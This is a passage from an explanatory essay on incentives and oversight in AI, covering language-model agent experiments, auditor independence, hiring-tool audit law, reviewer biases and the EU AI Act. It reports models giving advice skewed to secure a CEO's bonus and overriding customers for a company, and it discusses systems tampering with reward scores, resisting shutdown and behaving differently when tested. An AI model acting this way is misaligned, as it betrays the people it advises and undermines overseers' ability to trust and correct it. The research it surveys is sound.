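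To test this, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shop for customers while representing a company. In one scenario, the model represented Shell Oil, and a customer with $50,000 to spend wanted an electric car. The model could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000. The researchers also varied who would see the model's explanation, because principal-agent problems depend on who knows what.

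Across 960 trials, which included a second scenario, both models sometimes overrode the customer. GPT-3.5 adjusted more to who would see its explanation, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its given values. But the researchers had told the model that it was "deeply committed to Shell Oil" and believed in fossil fuels. The experiment shows how two old models handled conflicting instructions, but it is weak evidence that they had interests of their own.

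In the law article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) takes a middle position, finding limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue something like self-interest and pointing out that they can fail their users without it. For example, an agent built by a profit-making company might use a customer's confidential information for marketing. The conflict of interest is then between the customer and the company, so the ordinary theory applies directly.

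### Does it want its reward?

Even if an AI system acts as though it has goals, its reward may not be one of them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model in training but need not become its goal. An employee who hears about a bonus can decide to pursue it. In training, however, an algorithm uses the reward score to adjust the model's internal settings, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely even if the model has no information about the score.

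Kerr's argument mostly holds despite this objection. Kerr drew on expectancy theory, in which people do what they expect to be rewarded for, and operant conditioning, in which a reward strengthens the behaviour it follows. The second is a fair description of training an AI system, so a developer who rewards A will tend to get A, whether or not the system wants anything.

Turner's distinction matters more after training. A system that had only learned a habit would continue it, while one whose goal was reward might look for new ways to get it, including tampering with how people calculate the score. A developer can't tell from Kerr's examples which kind of system it has produced.

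Korinek and Balwit (2022) defend the comparison in *Aligned with Whom?*, where they see a "deeper equivalence" between giving a person incentives and giving a machine goals. An employer can't remove an employee's dislike of hard work, so it offers a bonus to work around it. Programmers also have to work around parts of a system they can't change. Conversely, parents and military leaders try to change what people want, which is closer to programming.

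The equivalence assumes that an agent's goals determine its actions in a given setting, and that an observer can infer the goals from the actions. It may hold well enough in that setting, but a salesperson who works hard for a bonus and one who enjoys selling can behave identically until the company withdraws the bonus. A developer would want to know which one a trained model resembles.

The objection is also relevant to proposals to pay AI agents by results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend modelling an agent as if it maximised its payment minus its costs, but they concede that its response to incentives depends on training. They also acknowledge that the assumption partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it.

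Their main example is about the company rather than the AI system. A user pays for an answer but can't see whether the provider used an expensive model or a cheap one. They describe a contract for a provider choosing between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The user pays $0.03 for any long answer. If the answer is short, the user has it checked against one from another model and pays $0.47 if it compares well. By their calculation, this leaves the user 14% better off than the best simpler contract they considered.

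The calculation assumes that the provider's only choice is which model to use. A real provider could instruct the cheapest model to write longer answers and collect the $0.03 each time, which is the kind of response Kerr warned about. The contract is still a reasonable use of economics, because a company does care about money.

### Competence and control

Kolt's central criticism is that incentives address the wrong problem. They are meant to correct motivation, as when a chief executive enriches themselves at the shareholders' expense. But an AI customer service agent that misstates company policy because a question is unfamiliar often lacks competence, and no reward offered at that point would help.

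People fail in this way too. Kolt acknowledges that John Hendry, a management scholar, made a similar observation about human agents in 2002. Some staff at Kerr's insurer couldn't tell from a doctor's statement which operation a patient had undergone, and paying them more would not have helped them work it out.

Korinek and Balwit describe three steps at which such failures can occur. The principal has to work out what they want, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into suitable actions. Kolt's customer service agent fails at the last step. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt carries out its instructions competently, but the developer conveyed the wrong objective. Kolt's criticism therefore limits the use of incentive theory but does not refute it. The criticism also applies less to more capable agents, which make fewer mistakes through lack of skill and can find more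 ways to exploit a faulty objective.

More capable agents can be harder to control. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked in 2020 what the principal-agent literature can teach us about very capable agents. An employer who relies on a contract needs some power over the other party, such as the ability to withhold pay or end the relationship. Kolt doubts that this power would carry over to AI agents. Fines and prison would not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist being shut down. Fines would work if the agent had a financial interest of its own, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

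Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer suggestions for systems they call "strongly strategic", which could manipulate people or protect their original reward. A developer might design the first reward so that the system loses nothing when people later correct it. The developer might also treat a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, although a system could exploit this by asking only about matters where it had little to lose. They describe these ideas as speculative. The multitask model is more useful for now because it applies to any system with an incomplete reward, including one that its developers can easily switch off.

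### An AI adviser and the CEO's bonus

Supervisors can influence employees' judgement because they usually have some say over pay, promotion and dismissal. An AI adviser has no salary or career to protect, so a theory based on self-interest gives no reason for its advice to depend on its place in the hierarchy. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether the advice depends on it anyway.

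Eight models played the role of financial adviser to a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals. The CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $9.84 million in half the trials and $9.77 million, $30,000 short of the target, in the other half. The model had to recommend how much to spend on a $75,000 research programme, an $80,000 marketing campaign or a $75,000 machine. Cutting research or marketing would raise income immediately but might reduce future sales. Under accounting rules, buying the machine had no effect on that year's operating income, so it served as a placebo.

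In So and Imas's experiment, two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the CEO, the board of directors or an external audit firm. The request also named the person or body that would receive the advice, so accountability and audience changed together. The case for each investment stayed the same, as did the instructions to be objective and to consider long-term shareholder value. They ran 40 trials of every combination on each model, and 5,757 of the 5,760 trials succeeded.

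They scored each recommendation by the share of the budget it would cut:

cut = (budget − recommended spending) ÷ budget

When the bonus was at stake, recommended cuts to research and marketing rose by 8.1 percentage points under the CEO, 3.5 under the board and 4.3 under the auditor. Some rise may be reasonable for a company about to miss a target, whoever the adviser reports to. So and Imas therefore measured the effect of the reporting line by subtraction:

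8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points

This difference is only weakly significant. Its p-value is 0.065 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and 0.129 on a two-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points, so the true difference could be zero. Comparing the CEO with the board and auditor together gives a difference of 4.2 points, with p-values of 0.027 (one-sided) and 0.055 (two-sided).

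The placebo result is clearer, since recommendations about the machine did not detectably change with the bonus under any reporting line. The models responded when a cut would help the company reach its target, rather than becoming more cautious about all spending whenever the company was near it.

The average also hides large differences between models. Under the CEO, five models increased their recommended cuts by 9.5 to 18.8 points. The other three showed no positive effect, with estimates of −0.4 for OpenAI's o4-mini, −1.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and −2.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight models to include some that they expected to respond more strongly than others. The average is therefore not an estimate for AI systems in general, and stronger models have since replaced several of those tested.

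A follow-up on four of the models provides better evidence. This time the model always reported to the CEO, but the bonus went either to the CEO or to another executive. The shortfall raised recommended cuts by 12.2 points when the CEO would benefit and by 4.2 points when the other executive would. The 8.0-point gap (one-sided p = 0.008) was positive in all four models. However, the documents stated whether the model reported to the beneficiary, which may have drawn attention to the relationship.

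The same follow-up included a condition with no personal bonus, in which the company would miss the earnings forecast it had given to shareholders. Recommended cuts rose by 13.6 points, about as much as when the supervisor's bonus was at stake. The comparison is imperfect because disappointing shareholders is a legitimate business concern, but it raises the possibility that the models treated the supervisor's target as though it were the company's. So and Imas call the behaviour "loyalty", which may imply more attachment than is needed to explain the results.

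Some recommendations closely matched the bonus threshold. Reducing the research budget from $75,000 to $45,000 frees exactly the missing $30,000. When the bonus was at stake, models chose that figure in 30 of 320 trials under the CEO and 13 of 320 under the auditor. They never chose it when the bonus was safe. So and Imas looked for this pattern after the main study, which makes the finding exploratory, but general caution does not easily explain it.

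So and Imas also used a language model to classify the reasons that models gave. Reporting to the CEO rather than the auditor made explicit calculations about the target 10.3 points more common. The differences in how often models treated the bonus as a goal or dismissed long-term value were smaller, and they were less stable when the classifier or its instructions changed.

In a further experiment, So and Imas specified how much future value the company would lose by cutting research, from $70,000 to $400,000. The bonus's effect differed more between reporting to the CEO and reporting to the auditor here, by 7.8 points, but this time most of the difference came from the auditor condition, where the bonus lowered recommended cuts by 6.9 points. It raised them by only 0.9 points under the CEO. These figures exclude one model, DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas dropped after it produced a large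 effect in the opposite direction. With it included, the difference is 4.2 points.

So and Imas class the behaviour as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they appear to want to hear. This mechanism is plausible, and Kerr's table of common follies includes organisations that hope for candour but reward agreement with the boss. Developers may be rewarding agreement too if people rate agreeable answers highly during training. However, the study did not test this explanation and had no human advisers for comparison.

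To test remedies a company could use, So and Imas gave models reporting to the CEO one of four extra instructions. Telling the model that an external auditor would review its advice did not help, nor did asking it to consider all stakeholders. Asking it to state any conflicts of interest reduced the effect by about a quarter, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true reduction could be zero.

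The fourth instruction named the CEO's bonus as a conflict of interest and told the model not to let it influence the recommendation. The effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9, although So and Imas had collected the baseline data three months earlier. The models could evidently give less biased advice, so a lack of competence is unlikely to explain the original result. But a company can write such an instruction only for a conflict it already knows about. To find others, So and Imas suggest giving an AI adviser the same task twice, changing only whether its supervisor stands to gain, and comparing the recommendations.

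## Incentives of auditors and responsible-AI staff

In So and Imas's experiment, an AI adviser's recommendations seemed to depend partly on whom it reported to. The people who check AI systems also report to someone, and they have fees to earn and careers to protect. An outside auditor may hope the audited company will hire them again. A company's own responsible-AI staff need the cooperation of product teams that want to launch on time.

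### How a client's fee affects judgement

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that auditors who depend on a client gradually come to see doubtful accounts as the client does, mostly without noticing. They call this "moral seduction", and were more concerned about it than about accountants who knowingly write false reports in return for a bribe. A company's managers have a large say in which firm audits them, what it earns and whether it keeps the work. The same firm may sell them consulting services, and its staff may hope to work for them one day.

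Incentives bias auditors through motivated reasoning, the tendency to demand less evidence for a conclusion one wants to be true. Suppose a client counts a $1 million debt from a struggling customer as an asset. An auditor who would like to approve the accounts may ask whether the customer could still pay. An auditor working for someone who might buy the company may ask whether the customer definitely will. Both questions are reasonable, but they lead to different answers. If the first auditor accepts the debt and the client lists $2 million of similar debts the next year, objecting would mean admitting that last year's report was too generous.

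*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on whether people believe their own slanted judgements. Participants read the same information about a company and valued it on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. Those representing the seller gave higher values. The researchers then asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, so participants no longer had a reason to please anyone, but the gap remained. This suggests that taking a side is enough to bias people's judgement, though the experiment can't show how large the bias is in real audits, because participants had no long relationship with a client and little money at stake.

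A common remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they recommended even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

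Auditors' lack of access is a separate problem from their lack of independence. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) contrasts auditors under contract to the company they examine with those who are not. Contracted auditors can see the company's records, but the company often selects and pays them, and more data would not remove their interest in keeping the client. Journalists, academics and campaigners choose their own targets, but they may face retaliation when they publish, and they struggle to get the information they need, such as a view inside a model, which more independence would not give them.

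Independent access would still not guarantee that audits lead to change. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022 and examined work by regulators, law firms, journalists and others. They found that only some audits had consequences such as a product redesign or policy change.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to an alternative system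 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants to repeat a random 20% of the readings (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

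Auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants violated the standard for particulates (soot and dust), whereas back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

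Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest people. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment.

The experiment is also better evidence about payment than about moral seduction. An honest but biased engineer might round a reading down or choose a favourable moment to take it. That is unlikely to turn a violation rate of 59% into one of 7%, so many auditors probably knew that their figures were wrong. The new system would help in either case, because it removed the reason to please the plant and made false readings easier to catch. If an auditor falsified 15 readings and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one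 check would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

### From smokestacks to models

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) used the Gujarat experiment and evidence from finance and health to propose rules for AI audits. They argue that requiring audits will achieve little unless lawmakers also decide who may conduct them, how auditors get access and what happens afterwards. Their proposals include a body to accredit and supervise AI auditors, as the United States has for the accountants who audit listed companies. The Gujarat results particularly support their proposal to stop audited companies from controlling their auditors' income.

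The rest of the experiment would be harder to copy because an AI audit involves many more choices than a particulate measurement, which an engineer with the right probe can repeat. In the Texas school district study described earlier, changing the score needed to count as selected changed which racial group appeared to be at a disadvantage. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same tool, and a back-check would not show which was right unless a regulator had set the method beforehand.

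The organisation or system being audited may also behave differently during the audit. A plant may run its filters only when it expects an inspector, which is why unannounced visits are useful. A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, even when nobody at the company intends this. An unannounced test would not help if the model can recognise it from its content. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

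Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. Few organisations have the skill to examine these models, so random assignment would mean choosing from very few auditors. Back-checks deter less when each auditor does few audits. An auditor who falsified two reports, each with a 20% chance of being checked, would have a 64% chance that neither was checked.

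Audits of hiring tools most closely resemble the Gujarat case. Thousands of employers use such tools, and a regulator with the underlying records could recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon. A city could use existing methods to assign auditors at random and check their work.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

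The published summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

The employer decides whether the law applies, and doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer could therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters give interviews slightly more weight than the software's score.

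If the employer does need an audit, it or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't work for either company, have a financial interest in either beyond the audit fee, or have helped to develop or use the tool. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who reports bad news may still lose the next contract, which is the conflict that Duflo and colleagues removed.

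*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

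Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This resembles the Gujarat readings just inside the limit, but there are innocent explanations. The tools may have had little adverse impact, or employers who saw low ratios may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them. Nobody repeated the calculations, so we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

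Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Interviewees said auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Auditors' access and independence were therefore both weak, even though a contract is supposed to provide access.

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants often have no way of knowing that software rejected them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law. Complaining could also be difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

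The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Their review resembled a back-check, although it tested the department's inspections rather than the auditors' calculations.

Random assignment of auditors would not have solved all of this, because employers in New York can declare themselves exempt, which the plants in the Gujarat experiment could not do. Before a central pool of auditors could make much difference, New York would need a list of the employers that use hiring tools, or at least a requirement that employers report why they consider themselves exempt.

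### Responsible-AI staff inside companies

Employees of the company that built a system do much of the checking before an outside auditor arrives. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of such work published between 2019 and August 2025. All nine reviewers had previously published similar studies, so they know the field well, but five work at Microsoft Research and are therefore assessing an industry that employs them.

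The review reports that companies' responsible-AI practices have improved. In early studies, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a scandal. In one study, some employers told staff to respond to public calamities and, ideally, avoid them. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated staff, regular fairness tests, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Some companies now apply responsible-AI criteria when they buy software as well as when they build it.

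Later studies often recruited people with specialist roles, which could explain some of the trend. One study reduces this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but that does not mean staff have time to work on it. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

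Companies have also begun to reward some of this work. Several recent studies found that some employees' performance targets now included good documentation of how a model performs. Deng and colleagues report that this kept people working on a laborious task that their predecessors had done voluntarily or not at all. But practitioners worried that documentation was becoming a formality.

The target may still be worthwhile. If a team doesn't record which data it used to train a model, nobody can properly investigate a complaint later. But as Kerr and the multitask model would predict, the target can also draw time away from work that is harder to measure, such as testing the model on users who speak a regional dialect.

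Responsibility for auditing and documenting models is often unclear. Some studies found that nobody was clearly in charge of the documentation, and teams struggled to update it each time a model changed. The problem grows when one company builds a product from another's model. The company selling the product may hold the user data needed to test for bias, while the model's developer knows how it was trained, so neither can do a complete audit alone.

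These conditions help to explain what organisational sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy but its daily work continues much as before. A company might announce fairness principles, appoint a review board and then release the product it would have released anyway. This can happen even when the people who wrote the principles are sincere, if the product team's deadlines and bonuses remain the same.

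Deng and colleagues cite an older example from Lauren Edelman's research on American employers. After Congress passed laws against discrimination, companies created personnel offices and complaint procedures. Courts began to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employees were treated no better than before. Something similar could happen with AI if regulators accept a review board's existence as proof that it has influence.

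In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked separately whether AI ethics staff could establish lasting practices in their companies and whether those practices changed products. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The group included software engineers, researchers, and product and project managers.

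The staff often succeeded at the first task. They began by building personal relationships with product teams, because companies had seldom specified how the two groups should work together. They then tried to make their work routine by adding steps to the release process, standardising documents and writing tools that other teams could reuse. A required release step may remain in place after someone changes jobs and the relationship is lost.

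Ethics staff had less success in changing products. They had no authority over them and depended on support from senior managers. Staff found it hard to make a convincing case about harms that had not happened yet, especially when preventing them would delay a launch or remove a feature. They were more persuasive when they told a product team that a change would help it comply with regulation or would improve the product's quality.

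If a company's speech recognition system makes twice as many errors with some accents, an ethics specialist can present this as a defect, which the product team already knows how to deal with. It would be much harder to argue that the company should not sell the system to an employer who wants to monitor private conversations, because the system might work perfectly and the sale might be legal. Ahlawat and colleagues call the narrow set of concerns that get through this process "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release.

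Their findings rest on what ethics staff remembered and chose to report. A product manager might say that some of the rejected proposals were impractical, or that the ethics team arrived too late. Still, the account fits the wider literature. Deng and colleagues also found that existing or expected regulation was one of the strongest arguments for investing in responsible AI. If that is right, a government that withdraws rules, even one that never inspects companies, weakens the position of responsible-AI staff inside them.

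The weakness of the evidence is that most of it comes from interviews, which can't show how much a particular reform would help. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Three observed people at work (contextual inquiry), and only two were controlled experiments. The interviews are useful for finding out what obstacles staff face, and because they agree across companies, it is unlikely that a few unhappy employees invented the problem.

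A company could test the effect of letting ethics reviewers delay launches by giving them that power in a randomly chosen half of its product teams, then comparing the defects that users later report in each half. The Gujarat researchers persuaded a state regulator to allow an experiment of this kind. AI companies routinely run randomised experiments on their users, so the method would be familiar.

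### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that evaluators commissioned by a company are not truly independent, because the company decides what they assess and on what terms. Those terms can vary considerably, as in a recent series of reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

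METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This removes the simplest form of the conflict of interest that Moore and colleagues described. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. After receiving the company's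 comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but kept its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement therefore offers limited reassurance, since more capable models would remove the main reason for it.

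The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had written, so they could find weaknesses in the argument more easily than facts that Anthropic had missed or left out.

Anthropic's decision not to use its veto counts in its favour, although readers can't know whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers more cautious. Readers also can't judge from published reviews how often companies suppress reviews, because a suppressed one might never become public.

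METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR later published an updated review alongside the original and explained the differences.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not approve or block publication, but METR did not design the exercise to hold them firmly to account.

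For a review published in November, Anthropic gave METR much more information about automated research, including extensive internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

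Greater access led to heavier redactions in METR's work on the subject. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers move faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason for secrecy, and one that pollution inspectors rarely have to consider. But the secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust METR about evidence they can't check, unless a second evaluator gets the same access.

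Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude may notice errors that people miss, but Anthropic trained it, so its review can't replace an outside one. An outside review requested by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would reduce the company's influence more, because the managers who wrote the report would have less control over who assessed it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

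## Cognitive biases of the people who check AI

An auditor with no financial stake in the result can still misjudge the evidence. Psychologists have described many such errors, and several affect the recruiters, officials and engineers who are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes.

### Five biases in one reviewer

Suppose Maria, a recruiter at a hospital group, reviews the output of an AI tool that scores applicants for nursing jobs from 0 to 100. The tool gives one applicant 38 and recommends rejecting her because it gave no credit for her six years at a foreign hospital.

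Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Maria shows it if she rejects the applicant without opening the application. Following wrong advice this way is an error of commission. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, Maria might not check for an expired nursing licence if the tool doesn't flag one.

Anchoring is the tendency for a starting figure to pull later estimates towards it. Maria might read the application carefully and think it worth 70, but settle on 55 because she has already seen the score of 38. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, class automation bias as a kind of anchoring. The two often occur together, but automation bias requires advice from a machine, whereas an anchor can also be a colleague's guess or even an irrelevant number.

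Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. If Maria already thinks the applicant is weak, she may study a four-month gap in the applicant's employment and skim the references.

Motivated reasoning starts from what a person wants rather than what they believe, and it can bias an auditor towards a paying client. Maria may have no opinion of the applicant, but another interview would mean working on Saturday, so she accepts a weak reason for rejection that she would normally question.

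Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or defended it. Maria persuaded the hospital to buy the tool last year. When foreign-trained nurses start to complain, she asks to give it another six months. She would not have asked for this if someone else had chosen the tool.

All five can lead to the same rejection, so an employer can't tell from one decision which of them affected it. The employer could find out more by changing one condition at a time. If Maria agreed with the score less often when she thought it came from a colleague, automation bias was probably contributing. Giving the case to someone who had no part in buying the tool would remove the escalation of commitment but not the anchor.

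### The argument for a human check

Lawmakers and companies often respond to worries about an AI system by promising that a person will review its decisions. Human review makes the system safer only if the reviewer notices wrong decisions, is willing and able to overrule them, and corrects more errors than they add.

For a yes-or-no decision, these conditions fit into one formula. Let e be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, n the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, and w the share of noticed errors that the reviewer overrules. Let h be the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

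final error rate = e(1 − nw) + (1 − e)h

Suppose the tool is wrong 10% of the time. Maria notices 70% of its errors and overrules 70% of those, so she corrects about half. She also overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. The final error rate is 9.6%, barely better than the tool alone. If the hospital buys a tool that is wrong only 5% of the time and Maria works as before, the final error rate is 7.3%, and the hospital would make fewer mistakes without her.

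Overseers need the right information to notice errors. According to Manheim and Homewood, an overseer generally needs to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, and how it responds when conditions change. Maria can find an overlooked job by reading one application, but to find discrimination that appears only as a difference in rates, she would need data on hundreds of applicants.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the systems improve.

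A reviewer who notices an error may still let it through. Herrmann argues in *Keeping the organization in the loop* (2025) that staff need enough time, explicit permission to reject the AI's output and encouragement from managers. Some employers provide none of these. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs that consist of approving decisions a computer has already made, and say this gives an automated process only a "veneer of human oversight".

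An employer cannot assume that reviewers will do more good than harm. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human review and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, fail to act when the algorithm misses something, and often override it in ways that make decisions worse. The second flaw follows from the first. The promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official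 who approved its output.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the case before the agency went ahead. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has since raised a similar concern, warning in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

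Human review can still catch errors, despite Green's criticism. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault once gave child welfare staff incorrect risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, and the authority to act on that evidence. A recruiter with 40 seconds per application has much less information to consider.

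### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, places most of the duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it safely.

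The provider must also enable these people to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output. The article calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

The wording requires awareness, but a person can be aware of a bias without resisting it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a vendor could add a warning to every screen while the hospital raised Maria's daily quota. But the Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

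Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistake.

These obligations do not yet apply to hiring tools. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission now says they will start on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes recruitment. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. A hiring tool already on sale to private employers by 2 December 2027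 will fall under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some employers may use older tools for years without these protections.

### Two experiments with biased hiring advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested how far people follow racially biased recommendations. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and got usable data from 528. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview.

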